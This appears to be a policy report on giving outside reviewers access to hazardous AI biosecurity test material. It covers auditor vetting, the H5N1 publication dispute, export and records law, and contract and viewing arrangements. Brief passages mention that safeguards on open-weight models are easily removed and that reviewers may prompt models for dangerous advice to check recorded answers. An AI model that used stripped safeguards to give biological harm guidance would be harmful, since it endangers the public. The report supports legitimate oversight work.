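The examiner would have to plant many errors. If a candidate finds 16 out of 20, the best estimate of her catch rate is 80%, but someone who catches only 60% of errors would do at least as well about one time in twenty. If she found 80 out of 100, the examiner could rule out a catch rate below about 72%. The catch rate affects how to interpret her later work. If she checks a sample of 60 items from the 300-item benchmark and finds no flaws, the result supports an upper limit of 22 flawed items in the whole benchmark if she catches 60% of flaws,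 compared with 13 if she catches all of them.

A demanding exam will leave few qualified auditors, at least at first. The existing pool is small, and many of its members know or have worked with staff at the companies they would assess. Kalkar and colleagues worry that such a group will share blind spots. In virology, some of the best-qualified people also have a conflict of interest because they wrote the benchmark questions. The Virology Capabilities Test alone had 68 contributors, and none of them should audit their own items.

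Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole result. For example, METR could examine a company's argument while two university virologists checked the answer key. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academics, including graduate students, and giving people without accreditation limited technical tasks. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company, but a recent employee might do a narrow piece of work under someone else's supervision. Kalkar and colleagues would bar anyone who directly holds shares in the company, or whose immediate family does.

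Audits may be required before enough qualified biologists are available to do them. Illinois requires audits from 2028 by people who are "competent" and financially independent, but it designates no body to decide who is competent. A developer could meet the deadline by hiring a firm that knows compliance well but has little knowledge of virology. Delaying every audit until enough specialists qualify would be worse, because much of the work needs no biology, such as comparing the list of test runs with the published results or checking whether anyone moved a threshold. A firm without a qualified biologist can do that part and state in its report that nobody checked the science.

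## Vetting the people who apply

An auditor who finds the errors planted in an exam has shown that she can check an answer key, but not that it is safe to give her one. People who run access schemes also have to judge whether applicants might misuse what they see. They can't observe intentions directly, so they rely on evidence about who applicants are, where they work, what they want and what other people know about them.

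### Seven checks

The table lists the usual checks, starting with the least burdensome.

| Check | What the gatekeeper looks at | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Photo ID matched to a live picture | Impostors; people who apply twice under different names | Everything about intentions |
| Affiliation | Work email, confirmation from the employer | False claims to work at a university or company | Front organisations; stolen accounts |
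| Stated purpose | A written account of the question and the material needed | Requests that make no sense or go beyond the purpose | A well-written lie |
| Track record | Publications, past projects, conference talks | People with no background in the field | Skilled people with bad intentions |
| References | Conversations with colleagues | Exaggerated roles; worries that colleagues already have | Problems that colleagues haven't noticed or won't mention |
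| Background check | Criminal, immigration and security records | Recorded crimes; known links to terrorism | Anyone with a clean record |
| Security clearance | A government investigation of finances, foreign ties and conduct | Debts, hidden foreign contacts, a pattern of dishonesty | Well-hidden problems; changes after approval |

A chatbot can write a convincing statement of purpose in a minute, so the statement is weak evidence by itself. It is more useful when the gatekeeper compares it with the request. If an applicant says they only want to confirm the 62% score on the invented 300-item benchmark but also requests transcripts, the gatekeeper should ask why, because confirming the score doesn't require them.

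AI companies already use some of these checks to decide who gets fuller access to their models for biology. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have trusted-access programmes that vet users, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Under OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*, applicants describe their organisation and how they plan to use the models. For less restricted versions of its services, the company also considers an institution's biosafety and security controls, according to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Good controls suggest that an institution supervises its laboratories well, but they are poor evidence of how an individual employee will handle a file outside the laboratory.

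An applicant's publication record is better evidence of competence than of good intentions. A virologist with 40 published papers is a better reviewer than a novice, but she would also be a more capable attacker if she meant harm. References can provide some evidence of intentions, especially if the gatekeeper contacts a colleague whom the applicant did not suggest.

Only a government can grant a security clearance. The process often takes months, and applicants usually have to be citizens sponsored by an employer or agency. A journal or non-profit can give weight to an applicant's existing clearance but can't order a new one.

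### How NIH and the FBI vet people

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs or funds repositories that release sensitive data, such as patients' genetic and clinical records, only to approved researchers. NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) requires applicants to be permanent employees at the level of a professor or senior researcher, which rules out graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians. They must apply from an institutional email address, and repositories have to reject requests from Gmail accounts. A different person, who has authority to sign contracts for the institution, must attest that the applicant works there and meets the criteria.

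The applicant also describes the research objectives, study design and analysis plan. Federal employees review the request, and both the applicant and the institution sign an agreement on how they will use the data. Approval lasts at most 12 months. To renew it, the applicant and the signing official confirm their identities again and report any publications and any violations of the terms.

For controlled studies in ImmPort, an immunology database, applicants typically prove their identity once by uploading a government photo ID and taking a selfie. NIH wants all its controlled-access repositories to meet this standard. In the meantime, it lets them use weaker checks, such as confirming that the applicant and the signing official both have email addresses at the institution.

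An employer's signature is a good safeguard against carelessness, because the employer can discipline staff who mishandle data. It is less useful against someone who plans to cause serious harm and doesn't expect to keep the job.

The United States uses a stricter check for people who handle select agents, the listed pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten health or agriculture. Each person needs a security risk assessment, which the programme's *Frequently asked questions* page, *Security Risk Assessments*, describes as an electronic records check. According to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024), applicants submit a form and fingerprints, and must be in the United States. Analysts search criminal, immigration, mental health and national security records, including data from the Defense Department and the Canadian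 police. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture then grants or denies access.

The analysts look for specific legal grounds for refusal, including a conviction or indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, illegal drug use, a dishonourable discharge from the military, and reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism. Someone who has used marijuana in the past year can fail, even in a state where it is legal. The FBI continues to monitor approved people and receives an automatic alert if one is arrested.

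By July 2024, the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and classed 500 people as restricted, or about 0.6%. In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program denied access to 18 people and referred 14 security matters to the FBI for possible investigation. These figures don't measure how many people meant harm. The 500 may include marijuana users who posed no danger, and a would-be attacker with a clean record would have passed. People who expected to fail may never have applied.

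### Two proposals for access to AI tools

In the framework that Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello wrote for NTI in January 2026, the required checks depend on the risk of the biological AI tool and on whether the user downloads the whole model or uses it through an online interface that the developer controls. Carter and Butchello based the framework on interviews with experts and six case studies of managed access.

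| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the model | Who may use it online |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

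Users count as identifiable and legitimate if they pass an automated email or phone check and show a link to a relevant institution or group. If they must also have a reason for access, they give stronger proof of identity, such as a video call or government ID, and show that they belong to the scientific community. If access is for a specific project, the gatekeeper checks funding documents or institutional support, or calls someone else at the institution who knows about the plans. DNA suppliers often go further for hazardous sequences and ask for a biosafety officer's signed approval.

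Online use needs less vetting than a download because the developer can monitor it. For the same reason, reviewers who view test material under supervision could face lighter checks than those who keep a copy.

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) put most of the responsibility for vetting on research institutions. They adapt anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to verify customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. A researcher applies through their own institution, which confirms their role and vouches for the intended use. The organisation that hosts the tool decides which institutions to trust. It also rejects people on government sanctions and terrorism lists, screens the tool's outputs, and looks for behaviour that doesn't fit the declared purpose. If an institution repeatedly vouches for people who misuse the tool, all its researchers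 can lose access.

This proposal is attractive because universities already know their staff, and tool hosts could adopt the system without a new law. But universities differ in how carefully they check. A busy administrator may sign whatever a professor submits, and the host may not find out until something goes wrong. Feldman and colleagues cite the select agent programme as a precedent for relying on institutions, but in that programme the FBI also checks every individual.

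Both proposals concern people who use AI tools. The host of a tool can watch someone's behaviour for months and cut them off after a suspicious request. A reviewer could learn everything hazardous in a transcript in an afternoon, and revoking her access afterwards would not undo that. The output screening and monitoring in *Know Your Scientist* would therefore give little protection here, so more depends on the checks before access. However, a gatekeeper can work out in advance the most that a reader could learn from a file, because its contents are fixed, whereas a tool can keep answering new questions.

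A biologist designing a vaccine can usually show a legitimate purpose with a grant and a project plan. A critic who wants to check a benchmark may have neither, so the gatekeeper should instead ask which claim the critic wants to check.

Feldman and colleagues also argue that people without an institution have little reason to use the most capable design tools, because a design usually has no practical effect until a laboratory tests it. Checking an answer key doesn't require a laboratory, however, so a rule that excluded people without an institution would turn away some who could do it well, such as a retired virologist working from home.

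### Why most refusals would be mistakes

In another invented example, 1,000 people apply to see some withheld test material, and two of them intend to misuse it. Screening stops 80% of ill-intentioned applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest. On average, the results would be:

| | Ill-intentioned | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2 | 998 | 1,000 |
| Refused | 1.6 | 49.9 | 51.5 |
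| Admitted | 0.4 | 948.1 | 948.5 |

Only 1.6 of the 51.5 refusals, or about 3%, are correct, even though the screening isn't especially bad. There are 499 legitimate applicants for each real threat, so wrongly refusing even a small share of legitimate applicants produces far more refusals than correctly refusing both threats would.

The screening still reduces the risk. One in 500 applicants is ill-intentioned, compared with about one in 2,400 of those admitted. But if the screening results for the two ill-intentioned applicants are independent, there is a 36% chance that at least one gets in (1 − 0.8²).

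A stricter screen that stopped 95% of ill-intentioned applicants but refused 20% of legitimate ones would reduce the chance that at least one ill-intentioned person gets in to about 10%. It would also turn away about 200 legitimate applicants, and fewer than 1% of refusals would be correct. This trade-off might be acceptable for the most hazardous files, but it would not be worth making for a grading rubric.

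The large number of wrongful refusals is a strong reason to allow appeals, but appeals could also let in more ill-intentioned applicants. Suppose every refused applicant appeals, and the panel admits 80% of the legitimate ones and 10% of the ill-intentioned ones. Wrongful refusals would fall from about 50 to 10, but the chance of admitting at least one ill-intentioned person would rise from 36% to 48%. The rise could be smaller, because an ill-intentioned applicant might avoid appealing for fear of attracting attention. The panel could probably make better decisions by seeking new evidence, such as a call to another colleague, than by rereading the same form.

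A gatekeeper also shouldn't treat a refusal as evidence of bad intent. Feldman and colleagues propose a registry through which AI tool hosts would tell each other about people who lost access for misuse. If gatekeepers added everyone they had refused, about 97% of the people added in this example would be innocent, and one mistake could shut a researcher out of every scheme.

Nobody knows the real proportion of ill-intentioned applicants, and it would be hard to measure in a small scheme. With 20 applicants a year and the same rates, a gatekeeper would wrongly refuse about one person a year and receive an ill-intentioned application about once every 25 years. Years without an incident would therefore be little evidence that the screening worked.

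If a single bad reader could do serious damage, the gatekeeper needs protection that still works when vetting fails, such as showing each reviewer only a sample. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra argues that there will always be ways around any single safeguard. Her team's strategy against a pandemic-scale attack has four defences: managing access to information, keeping attackers from getting the DNA and RNA they would need, detecting misuse early, and being able to respond to an attack and trace who was responsible.

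Guerra's team also found that removing the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download, was cheap and easy. Someone refused a set of transcripts might get similar answers from one of these models. But an attacker could use an expert-checked answer key to learn which answers to believe, so strict vetting makes more sense for the key than for ordinary model outputs.

### Who gets shut out

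The retired virologist would fail NIH's requirements at the first step because she has no employer. A postdoctoral researcher could not apply in their own name, although a senior colleague could add them to a request. These rules suit repositories whose users mostly work in established research groups. They work less well for checking a company's safety claims, because some of the most useful critics may be freelancers, journalists with scientific training or former employees.

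NTI warns that measures of legitimacy often favour well-resourced, established organisations over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. An automated check may reject a laboratory because it has an unfamiliar web address or few publications. One of NTI's interviewees wanted a person to make these decisions, and several called for flexible criteria, like those of the IBBIS committee.

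Commercial rules can exclude people too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements can request access to the life sciences model, while academic laboratories at US universities have a separate route. An AI company can reasonably choose its customers this way, but if it used the same rules to decide who may review its safety evidence, it would favour reviewers who already do business with it.

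One remedy, described in *Know Your Scientist*, is for an institution to sponsor someone it doesn't employ. The institution applies on the person's behalf, checks their background and proposed use, and takes responsibility for supervising them. Any misuse would count against the sponsor. A university could sponsor the retired virologist, or a large laboratory could sponsor a colleague at a small one.

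A university has little to gain from sponsoring an outside critic, and a lot to lose if its own researchers might lose access as a result. It may also receive money from the company whose work the critic wants to check. Feldman and colleagues treat an institution's unwillingness to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk, but an institution may turn down a critic only to avoid trouble. A fairer scheme would let scientific societies sponsor applicants too, limit the penalty for one honest mistake, and ignore earlier refusals to sponsor.

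Researchers in countries under export restrictions face a legal barrier that a sponsor can't remove. The US select agent rules exclude nationals of countries the government has designated as repeat supporters of international terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents. NIH also bars specified users from its controlled-access data. A scheme for test material could still give affected researchers whatever is safe to publish, such as the marks for each question. These researchers could also propose checks for an eligible reviewer to run, as long as the reviewer's report to them contains no restricted material.

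Some qualified people will not apply. NTI's interviewees noted that international users might find it difficult to join a platform run by the US government. One said that some scientists may not want to identify themselves in case their research interests make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. NIH requires its repositories to publish the names and institutions of approved users. That helps outsiders see who gets access, but it could deter a critic who depends on industry funding. Publishing only the types of institution and their countries would be a reasonable compromise.

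### The vetted insider

The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, are the best-known case in biology of an attack attributed to a trusted insider. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had sent them. Ivins had worked on anthrax for years and helped the FBI analyse evidence early in the investigation. He died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case against him. In 2011, a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

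If the Justice Department was right about Ivins, most of the checks in the table would have failed to stop him. He was who he claimed to be, worked at a respected institution, had a legitimate reason to handle anthrax and was an expert in the field. After the attacks, the government introduced security risk assessments for people who handle select agents, and Ivins kept working with anthrax until late 2007. Those assessments disqualify people on mental health grounds based on court findings or commitment to an institution, so a history of ordinary psychiatric treatment would not have disqualified him.

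In 2011, a panel led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff reported on its review of Ivins's psychiatric records. It concluded that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance, and that the Army could have obtained the relevant information by following up. This suggests that a more thorough investigation can catch things that a records check misses, although the panel already knew that the Justice Department had accused Ivins. Very few people with a psychiatric history are dangerous, so a scheme that refused everyone with such a history would make many more mistakes than the scheme in the invented example, and could discourage people from seeking treatment.

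Feldman and colleagues concede that no system of access control fully solves the insider problem. A more proportionate step for an access scheme would be to make each approval expire and to ask sponsors to report serious concerns about a reviewer's conduct. The gatekeeper could then withhold further files from that reviewer, who would still know what they had already read.

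## Writing the legal agreement

Approved reviewers usually sign a contract before they see the material. The contract limits what they may do with it, and a good one also protects their right to report what they find. But some laws, particularly those on exports and public records, bind both sides regardless of the contract's terms. In 2012, those laws helped defeat a US government plan to share the details of two bird flu papers only with selected readers.

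### The H5N1 papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed about 60% of those with confirmed infections. By that year, two NIH-funded teams had altered it in different ways, and both had viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, a common laboratory stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted to *Nature*.

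The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert panel, whether the papers were safe to publish. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that eight members received the manuscripts by courier from 12 October 2011, with instructions to protect them and destroy them after review. On 21 November, the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods and data that would let someone repeat the experiments. Approved scientists and health officials would get the full details.

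The board had never advised restricting a paper. In a later statement, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), its members wrote that they had been unanimous. The US health department accepted the advice, and NIH announced it on 20 December. By then the government was working on a way to give secure access to people with a legitimate need. The advice did not bind the journals, but both held the papers back.

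The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people together in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012 to discuss the papers. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security and agreed that redaction was not viable in this case. Nobody had a practical way to share the details with health officials in many countries and keep them confidential, and national and international laws made it hard to create one quickly. Some participants also thought that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing details, because the methods were not new.

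The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, after some scientific clarifications. The health department agreed on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

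### How far the law explains the reversal

Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told board members that export controls and other countries' freedom of information laws would make it impossible to set up selective release quickly. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, said in a radio report carried by GBH (2012) that officials had cited "various legal and security impediments" to sharing the details with only some people. Even the March meeting required export licences from the US and Dutch governments so that foreign experts could read the revised papers. The experts read paper copies and had to hand them back.

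The board's written findings gave mainly scientific and diplomatic reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce viruses both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New unpublished data from the field suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The majority also feared that withholding the details would damage international cooperation on influenza. Members also had a classified security briefing, so outsiders can't fully reconstruct what changed their minds.

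The scientific reasons are probably enough to explain the vote to publish Kawaoka's paper. He had put an altered H5N1 protein into a milder flu virus, and the hybrid did not kill the ferrets it infected. Existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Even the six members who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper voted to publish this one.

The legal obstacle probably mattered more for Fouchier's paper. The six members who voted against publication believed the paper would directly help someone misuse the research. The board's acting chair, Paul Keim, said even the 12 who voted for publication were uneasy about how dangerous the virus was. He and several colleagues said controlled access would still have been the preferred option. Without it, members had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. If controlled access had been available and three of the 12 had chosen it,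 full publication would have had only nine of the 18 votes.

One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, offered another explanation. He complained that the presentations at the March meeting were one-sided and designed to favour publication. The NIH official responsible for the board disagreed.

The legal obstacle was also partly due to a lack of time. Gottron and Shea (2012), in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for the US Congress, suggested that enough federal investment might overcome the difficulties. The government already ran restricted databases and vetted people who handled dangerous pathogens. The board urged the government to build a system for the next case. The editors of *Science* supported an international system, but *Nature*'s editors ruled out limiting access to selected readers in future. *Science* later accepted the IBBIS scheme, whose organisers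 had more than a year to plan it.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also faced Dutch export rules. On 7 March 2012, the Dutch health minister told parliament that sending the details of his H5N1 study outside the European Union required an export permit, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). Tu's *Between Publishing and Perishing* puts the possible penalty for publishing without a permit at six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. Fouchier applied under protest and received the permit on 27 April.

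Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, then sued, arguing that the EU rules exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and that his work qualified on both grounds. In September 2013, a district court ruled for the government. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) reports that the court called making H5N1 airborne "a practical goal" that went beyond basic research. The court also held that scientists have no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic.

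An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in 2015. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) dates the decision to 15 July, while slides hosted by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, date it to 22 June. The judges held that Erasmus had no case because Fouchier already had his licence, and did not settle whether the research was basic.

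Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that the common opinion was that scientists still needed a licence. He said anyone who objected should go to court before applying for one. Erasmus spent about three years in dispute and never got an answer to its main question, so for evaluation material it would be better to ask the licensing authority for a written opinion while the scheme is still being designed.

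### Why selective sharing can lose an exemption

Export controls cover some technical information as well as equipment and pathogens. Gottron and Shea explain that the United States exempts "fundamental research" if scientists in the field would ordinarily publish it and share it widely. It must also have no prepublication review, except to protect patents or proprietary information. A researcher who agrees to show the results only to selected people may no longer meet these conditions. For example, both H5N1 teams reluctantly accepted limited distribution of their papers, and export controls then applied while publication was on hold.

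US policy, set out in a 1985 presidential directive, was also to either leave fundamental research unrestricted or classify it. Tu points out that the board's first recommendation did neither. The withheld details would have lost the legal advantages of open research without being covered by the established rules for handling classified documents.

An AI developer's private benchmark has probably never qualified for the research exemption, because the developer never meant to publish it. The developer may therefore need a licence the first time a reviewer abroad asks to see the file. Sharing it within the US may also require one, because US rules treat releasing controlled information to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export". If an American reviewer shows a controlled protocol to a Brazilian colleague in the next office, that may count as an export to Brazil.

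However, the controls apply only to information that the official lists cover, such as some technology for producing listed pathogens. They do not cover a table of 300 right-or-wrong marks, but they might cover a detailed protocol for growing a listed virus. This is another reason to sort the material piece by piece, because one controlled page could otherwise delay a whole file.

The table gives the main rules. Governments amend them and officials interpret them case by case, so a scheme needs current advice in each country where it has reviewers.

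| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main export exemptions | Published information; fundamental research that the researchers are free to publish | Information in the public domain; basic scientific research (Regulation 2021/821) | The same two exemptions, kept after leaving the EU |
| What counts as an export | Sending information abroad, or releasing it to a foreign national at home | Sending information outside the EU, or making it available online to someone there | Sending information abroad, including electronically |
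| Public records law | Freedom of Information Act, for federal agencies | Regulation 1049/2001, for EU institutions; national laws for other bodies | Freedom of Information Act 2000, for most public bodies |
| Grounds for refusal most likely to apply | Classification; another statute; confidential commercial information | Public security; commercial interests | National security; health and safety; information given in confidence; commercial interests |

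Under the EU and UK definitions, the exemption for public information covers only information that is available without restrictions on passing it on. A file released under a confidentiality agreement does not qualify, even if any qualified scientist can sign and many do.

### When a public body holds the file

If a developer gives its answer key to a government institute, anyone, including journalists and competitors, can request the institute's copy under freedom of information law. The institute can often refuse, but it needs a legal ground, and a promise in a contract can't override the law.

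Danger alone may not be a sufficient ground for withholding a record. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered a request for data and maps about explosives stored at a naval base. The Navy argued that publication could threaten security, but the court held that the exemption it had relied on covered only personnel matters. A federal agency with a hazardous transcript would also have to find an exemption that fits. It could classify the transcript, but then most outside reviewers could not read it. It could argue that the transcript is confidential business information, but that argument is easier to make for a company's private benchmark than for a test the agency wrote.

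British officials have more grounds for refusing a request, since their freedom of information act covers risks to health and safety. But they usually have to weigh that risk against the public interest in disclosure, so a developer can't be certain they will withhold its material.

The simplest precaution is for officials to read the file on the developer's computers and take no copy. Their own notes may still be public records, so they can identify questions by number instead of copying them out. Academics face the same problem, because the Freedom of Information Act covers UK universities and state records laws cover many American state universities. A virologist at one of these universities should keep restricted files out of her work email.

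Public records laws also help critics. Someone who suspects that an institute gave a developer an easy review can request the correspondence between the two. The contract should therefore identify the hazardous pages and leave everything else under the ordinary disclosure rules. An agreement that marks every email as confidential would be harder to defend if challenged.

### The main clauses

Lawyers often start from a standard nondisclosure agreement, which companies use to protect business secrets. It usually treats almost everything the recipient learns as confidential, which is unsuitable for someone whose job is to report findings to the public. The table suggests terms for a reviewer of evaluation material, and its time periods are only illustrative.

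| Clause | A workable term | The problem it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Check the claims in an attached list, follow up related problems, and report on both | The developer calls unexpected criticism a misuse |
| Storage | Keep each tier on a specific device or in a specific room | The two sides disagree about what "reasonable security" means |
| Copying | Copy no restricted text, but take notes by item number | The reviewer can't reconstruct her own reasoning |
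| Destruction | Delete the files 30 days after publication, while a third party keeps a sealed set | Nobody can settle a later dispute about what the files contained |
| Breach | Report any loss within 24 hours; penalties depend on intent and harm | People hide small accidents |
| Liability | A cap for honest mistakes and no cap for deliberate disclosure | Only rich institutions can afford to sign |
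| Term | Access ends on a fixed date; secrecy ends when the material becomes public | The reviewer has to keep quiet about things anyone can look up |

The terms on permitted use cause the most trouble. Suppose the virologist in the earlier example has permission to check the answers in a 300-item benchmark and notices that 20 of the questions are near-duplicates, which makes the test less informative than it looks. Reporting this could breach a clause that limits her to "verifying the answer key". The clause should let her follow up on problems like this but forbid her to pass the questions on or use them to train a model.

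The contract should also list what the developer must provide. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on embedded assessors' access rights, and a procedure for requesting more access, before the work begins. Remote reviewers need the same protection, because otherwise the developer could cut off their access once they start finding mistakes.

A strict destruction clause makes it safer to trust the reviewer with the material, but it leaves her without evidence if the developer later claims that she misread a question. One information-handling term that Charnock and colleagues list is escrow, in which a third party holds an evaluator's notes. The third party could also hold the exact file that she reviewed, with its hash, and open it only if there is a dispute.

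The main use of unlimited liability is to deter carelessness, and a cap large enough to hurt would do that too. No individual could pay for a catastrophe, and a university's lawyers might spend months resisting an unlimited clause. The institution should sign alongside the reviewer, as it does for NIH data, since it can insure itself. The developer should also be able to ask a court to stop the release of hazardous text, because money paid afterwards would not undo the release.

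Courts can also order a reviewer to hand over documents, for example in a lawsuit against the developer. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the reviewer notify the developer where the law allows. Either side could then ask the judge for a protective order, which limits who may read the documents.

### Protection for good-faith work

A reviewer may need to do things that a developer's rules normally forbid, such as asking a model for dangerous advice to check whether the recorded answers are typical. The contract should therefore include a safe harbour, which Charnock and colleagues define as a promise not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. They borrow the idea from cybersecurity, where many organisations promise not to sue people who follow a published policy when finding and reporting flaws in their systems.

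The promise needs limits, or it would also protect a reviewer who copied files she had no reason to open. The contract can list the permitted methods and require the reviewer to stop and report if she finds anything outside the scope. It should also bar the developer from suspending her account for prompts that the review requires. The contract has no effect on automated filters, so someone at the company has to exempt her account before she begins.

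A developer can promise only that it won't take action itself. It can't stop a prosecutor from enforcing export law, or another company from suing over its own confidential data. The safe harbour does not replace any export licence a reviewer needs.

The contract should also let the reviewer take serious concerns to a suitable authority. Whistleblower laws often protect employees, and an unpaid outside reviewer may not count as one. The contract can name a government office that may lawfully receive the hazardous details and state that reporting to it in good faith is not a breach. Without this, a reviewer who found evidence of serious danger might risk a lawsuit by reporting it.

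### The right to publish criticism

A developer has good reason to read a reviewer's draft, because the reviewer may have included something hazardous by mistake. But if the developer can withhold approval for any reason, readers will see only the reviews it likes. Charnock and colleagues discuss an "exit clause" that would let the developer block the findings, though the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the assessment. They note that such a clause could encourage companies to take part, but a reviewer who accepts one gives up the main reason for an outside check.

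Limits on redaction are a better protection, but they depend on how the contract defines what a developer may remove. Amodei's proposal for embedded assessments would allow redaction of four kinds of information: security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive, and confidential to other parties. "Commercially sensitive" is the riskiest category, since almost any bad result could hurt a company's sales. The proposal also protects unfavourable findings, but the two sides could still argue about which rule applies. A contract for reviewing biological test material can usually avoid this argument by allowing redaction only of hazardous detail, plus a short list of actual trade secrets if the reviewer will see any.

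A clause on these lines might read:

> **Confidentiality and publication.** The Reviewer will not publish Hazardous Detail, which means technical information from the restricted files that is not already public and would meaningfully help a reader cause biological harm. Hazardous Detail does not include scores, error counts, the Reviewer's conclusions stated without such information, or an account of what the Developer provided or refused. The Reviewer will send the Developer a draft. Within ten working days, the Developer may point out factual errors and propose redactions of Hazardous Detail, with a reason for each. The Developer may not otherwise change, delay or prevent publication. The Reviewer may state that the Developer requested redactions and whether they affect her conclusions.

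Suppose the virologist writes in her draft that the answer key is wrong for two of the 60 questions she checked. She adds that one of the two concerns a failed step in growing a virus, and she explains the real cause of the failure. The developer could ask her to remove that explanation but not the figure of two in 60, even if that figure means the model may have crossed a safety threshold.

The definition is harder to apply when the conclusion is informative. "The model found a workable way around a known obstacle" is safe enough to publish, but it becomes hazardous if it names the obstacle and the solution. The clause therefore protects a conclusion only when the reviewer states it without the technical information.

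A clause requiring a hazard check of the reviewer's draft before publication can also affect her position under US export law. A university scientist's work normally counts as fundamental research, which is exempt, but the exemption may not apply if she has accepted prepublication review for security reasons. Her report would be exempt as public information once published. Until then, she should treat the draft like the restricted files and not send it to colleagues abroad. Her university may also have a policy against contracts that restrict publication, so she should show the clause to its export control office before signing.

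### Settling a disputed redaction

The two sides will sometimes disagree about whether a passage is hazardous. If the developer has the final word, it can cut anything by calling it dangerous. If the reviewer has it, one mistake could release something that nobody can take back. A third party can decide instead, provided that both sides choose the person before the review begins and the contract sets a deadline:

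> **Disputed redactions.** If the Reviewer rejects a proposed redaction, she will send the passage to the Referee within two working days. The Referee is a biosecurity specialist whom both parties chose before the review began and who works for neither. Each party may submit one page of argument. Within five working days, the Referee will accept the redaction, reject it, or supply safer wording that keeps the Reviewer's point. This decision binds both parties. The Reviewer may publish the rest of her report in the meantime. If the Referee misses the deadline, the substitute Referee has three working days to decide. If neither decides in time, the Reviewer may publish without the passage and state that its removal is in dispute.

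In the virologist's case, the developer might want to cut the whole sentence about the failed step, and she might object that readers need to know what kind of error she found. The referee could replace the sentence with "one answer gives the wrong cause for a failed laboratory step", which shows how serious the error is without giving the correct cause. A referee who could only accept or reject the cut would have to either leave a small hazard in the report or make the report vague.

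The developer has ten working days to comment, the reviewer has two to refer the dispute, the referee has five and the substitute has three. The process takes at most 20 working days, or about four weeks, and the reviewer can publish everything that isn't in dispute after the first two weeks. The model may come out sooner than that, so she should ask for the files well before the release date.

The rule for a missed deadline was the hardest part to draft. If the passage automatically became public, an overworked referee could cause a leak by failing to reply. The sample clause instead keeps the passage out if the referee misses the deadline. This gives the developer some reason to hope for delay, but the developer gains little because the error count and the conclusion appear anyway, next to a note that the developer wanted something removed.

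## Setting up how the material is viewed

A contract can forbid a reviewer to copy an answer key but can't physically prevent it. Where the files are kept and what she can do with them determine how easily she could copy the key and how much of the developer's claim she can check.

### Five arrangements

The simplest arrangement is to send the reviewer a copy of the files. The holder can instead let her read them in a supervised room, or through a website that blocks downloads and records what she opens. In a secure computing environment, like the research platforms proposed for pathogen data, she runs her own analyses where the files are held and can take out only results that have been checked. The holder can also run a program she writes and send her the output, so that she never sees the files.

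| Arrangement | What the reviewer can verify | What can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a copy | Anything in the files, with her own tools and at her own pace | The whole file, through theft, carelessness or a forwarded email |
| Monitored online viewer | The wording of questions, answers and transcripts, but little that needs calculation | Photographs of the screen; what she remembers |
| Supervised reading room | The same, and she can question staff on the spot | Her notes; what she remembers |
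| Secure computing environment | Scores, duplicates and statistics, and the text if she may open it | Text hidden in the results; what she remembers |
| Holder runs her code | Calculations only, if the holder runs the code honestly | Whatever the output contains; her methods, to the holder |

A virologist who doubts the answer key to the hypothetical 300-item benchmark has to read questions, so a reading room is enough. A statistician who suspects that many questions are near-duplicates needs to run software on all 300 but may not need to read any.

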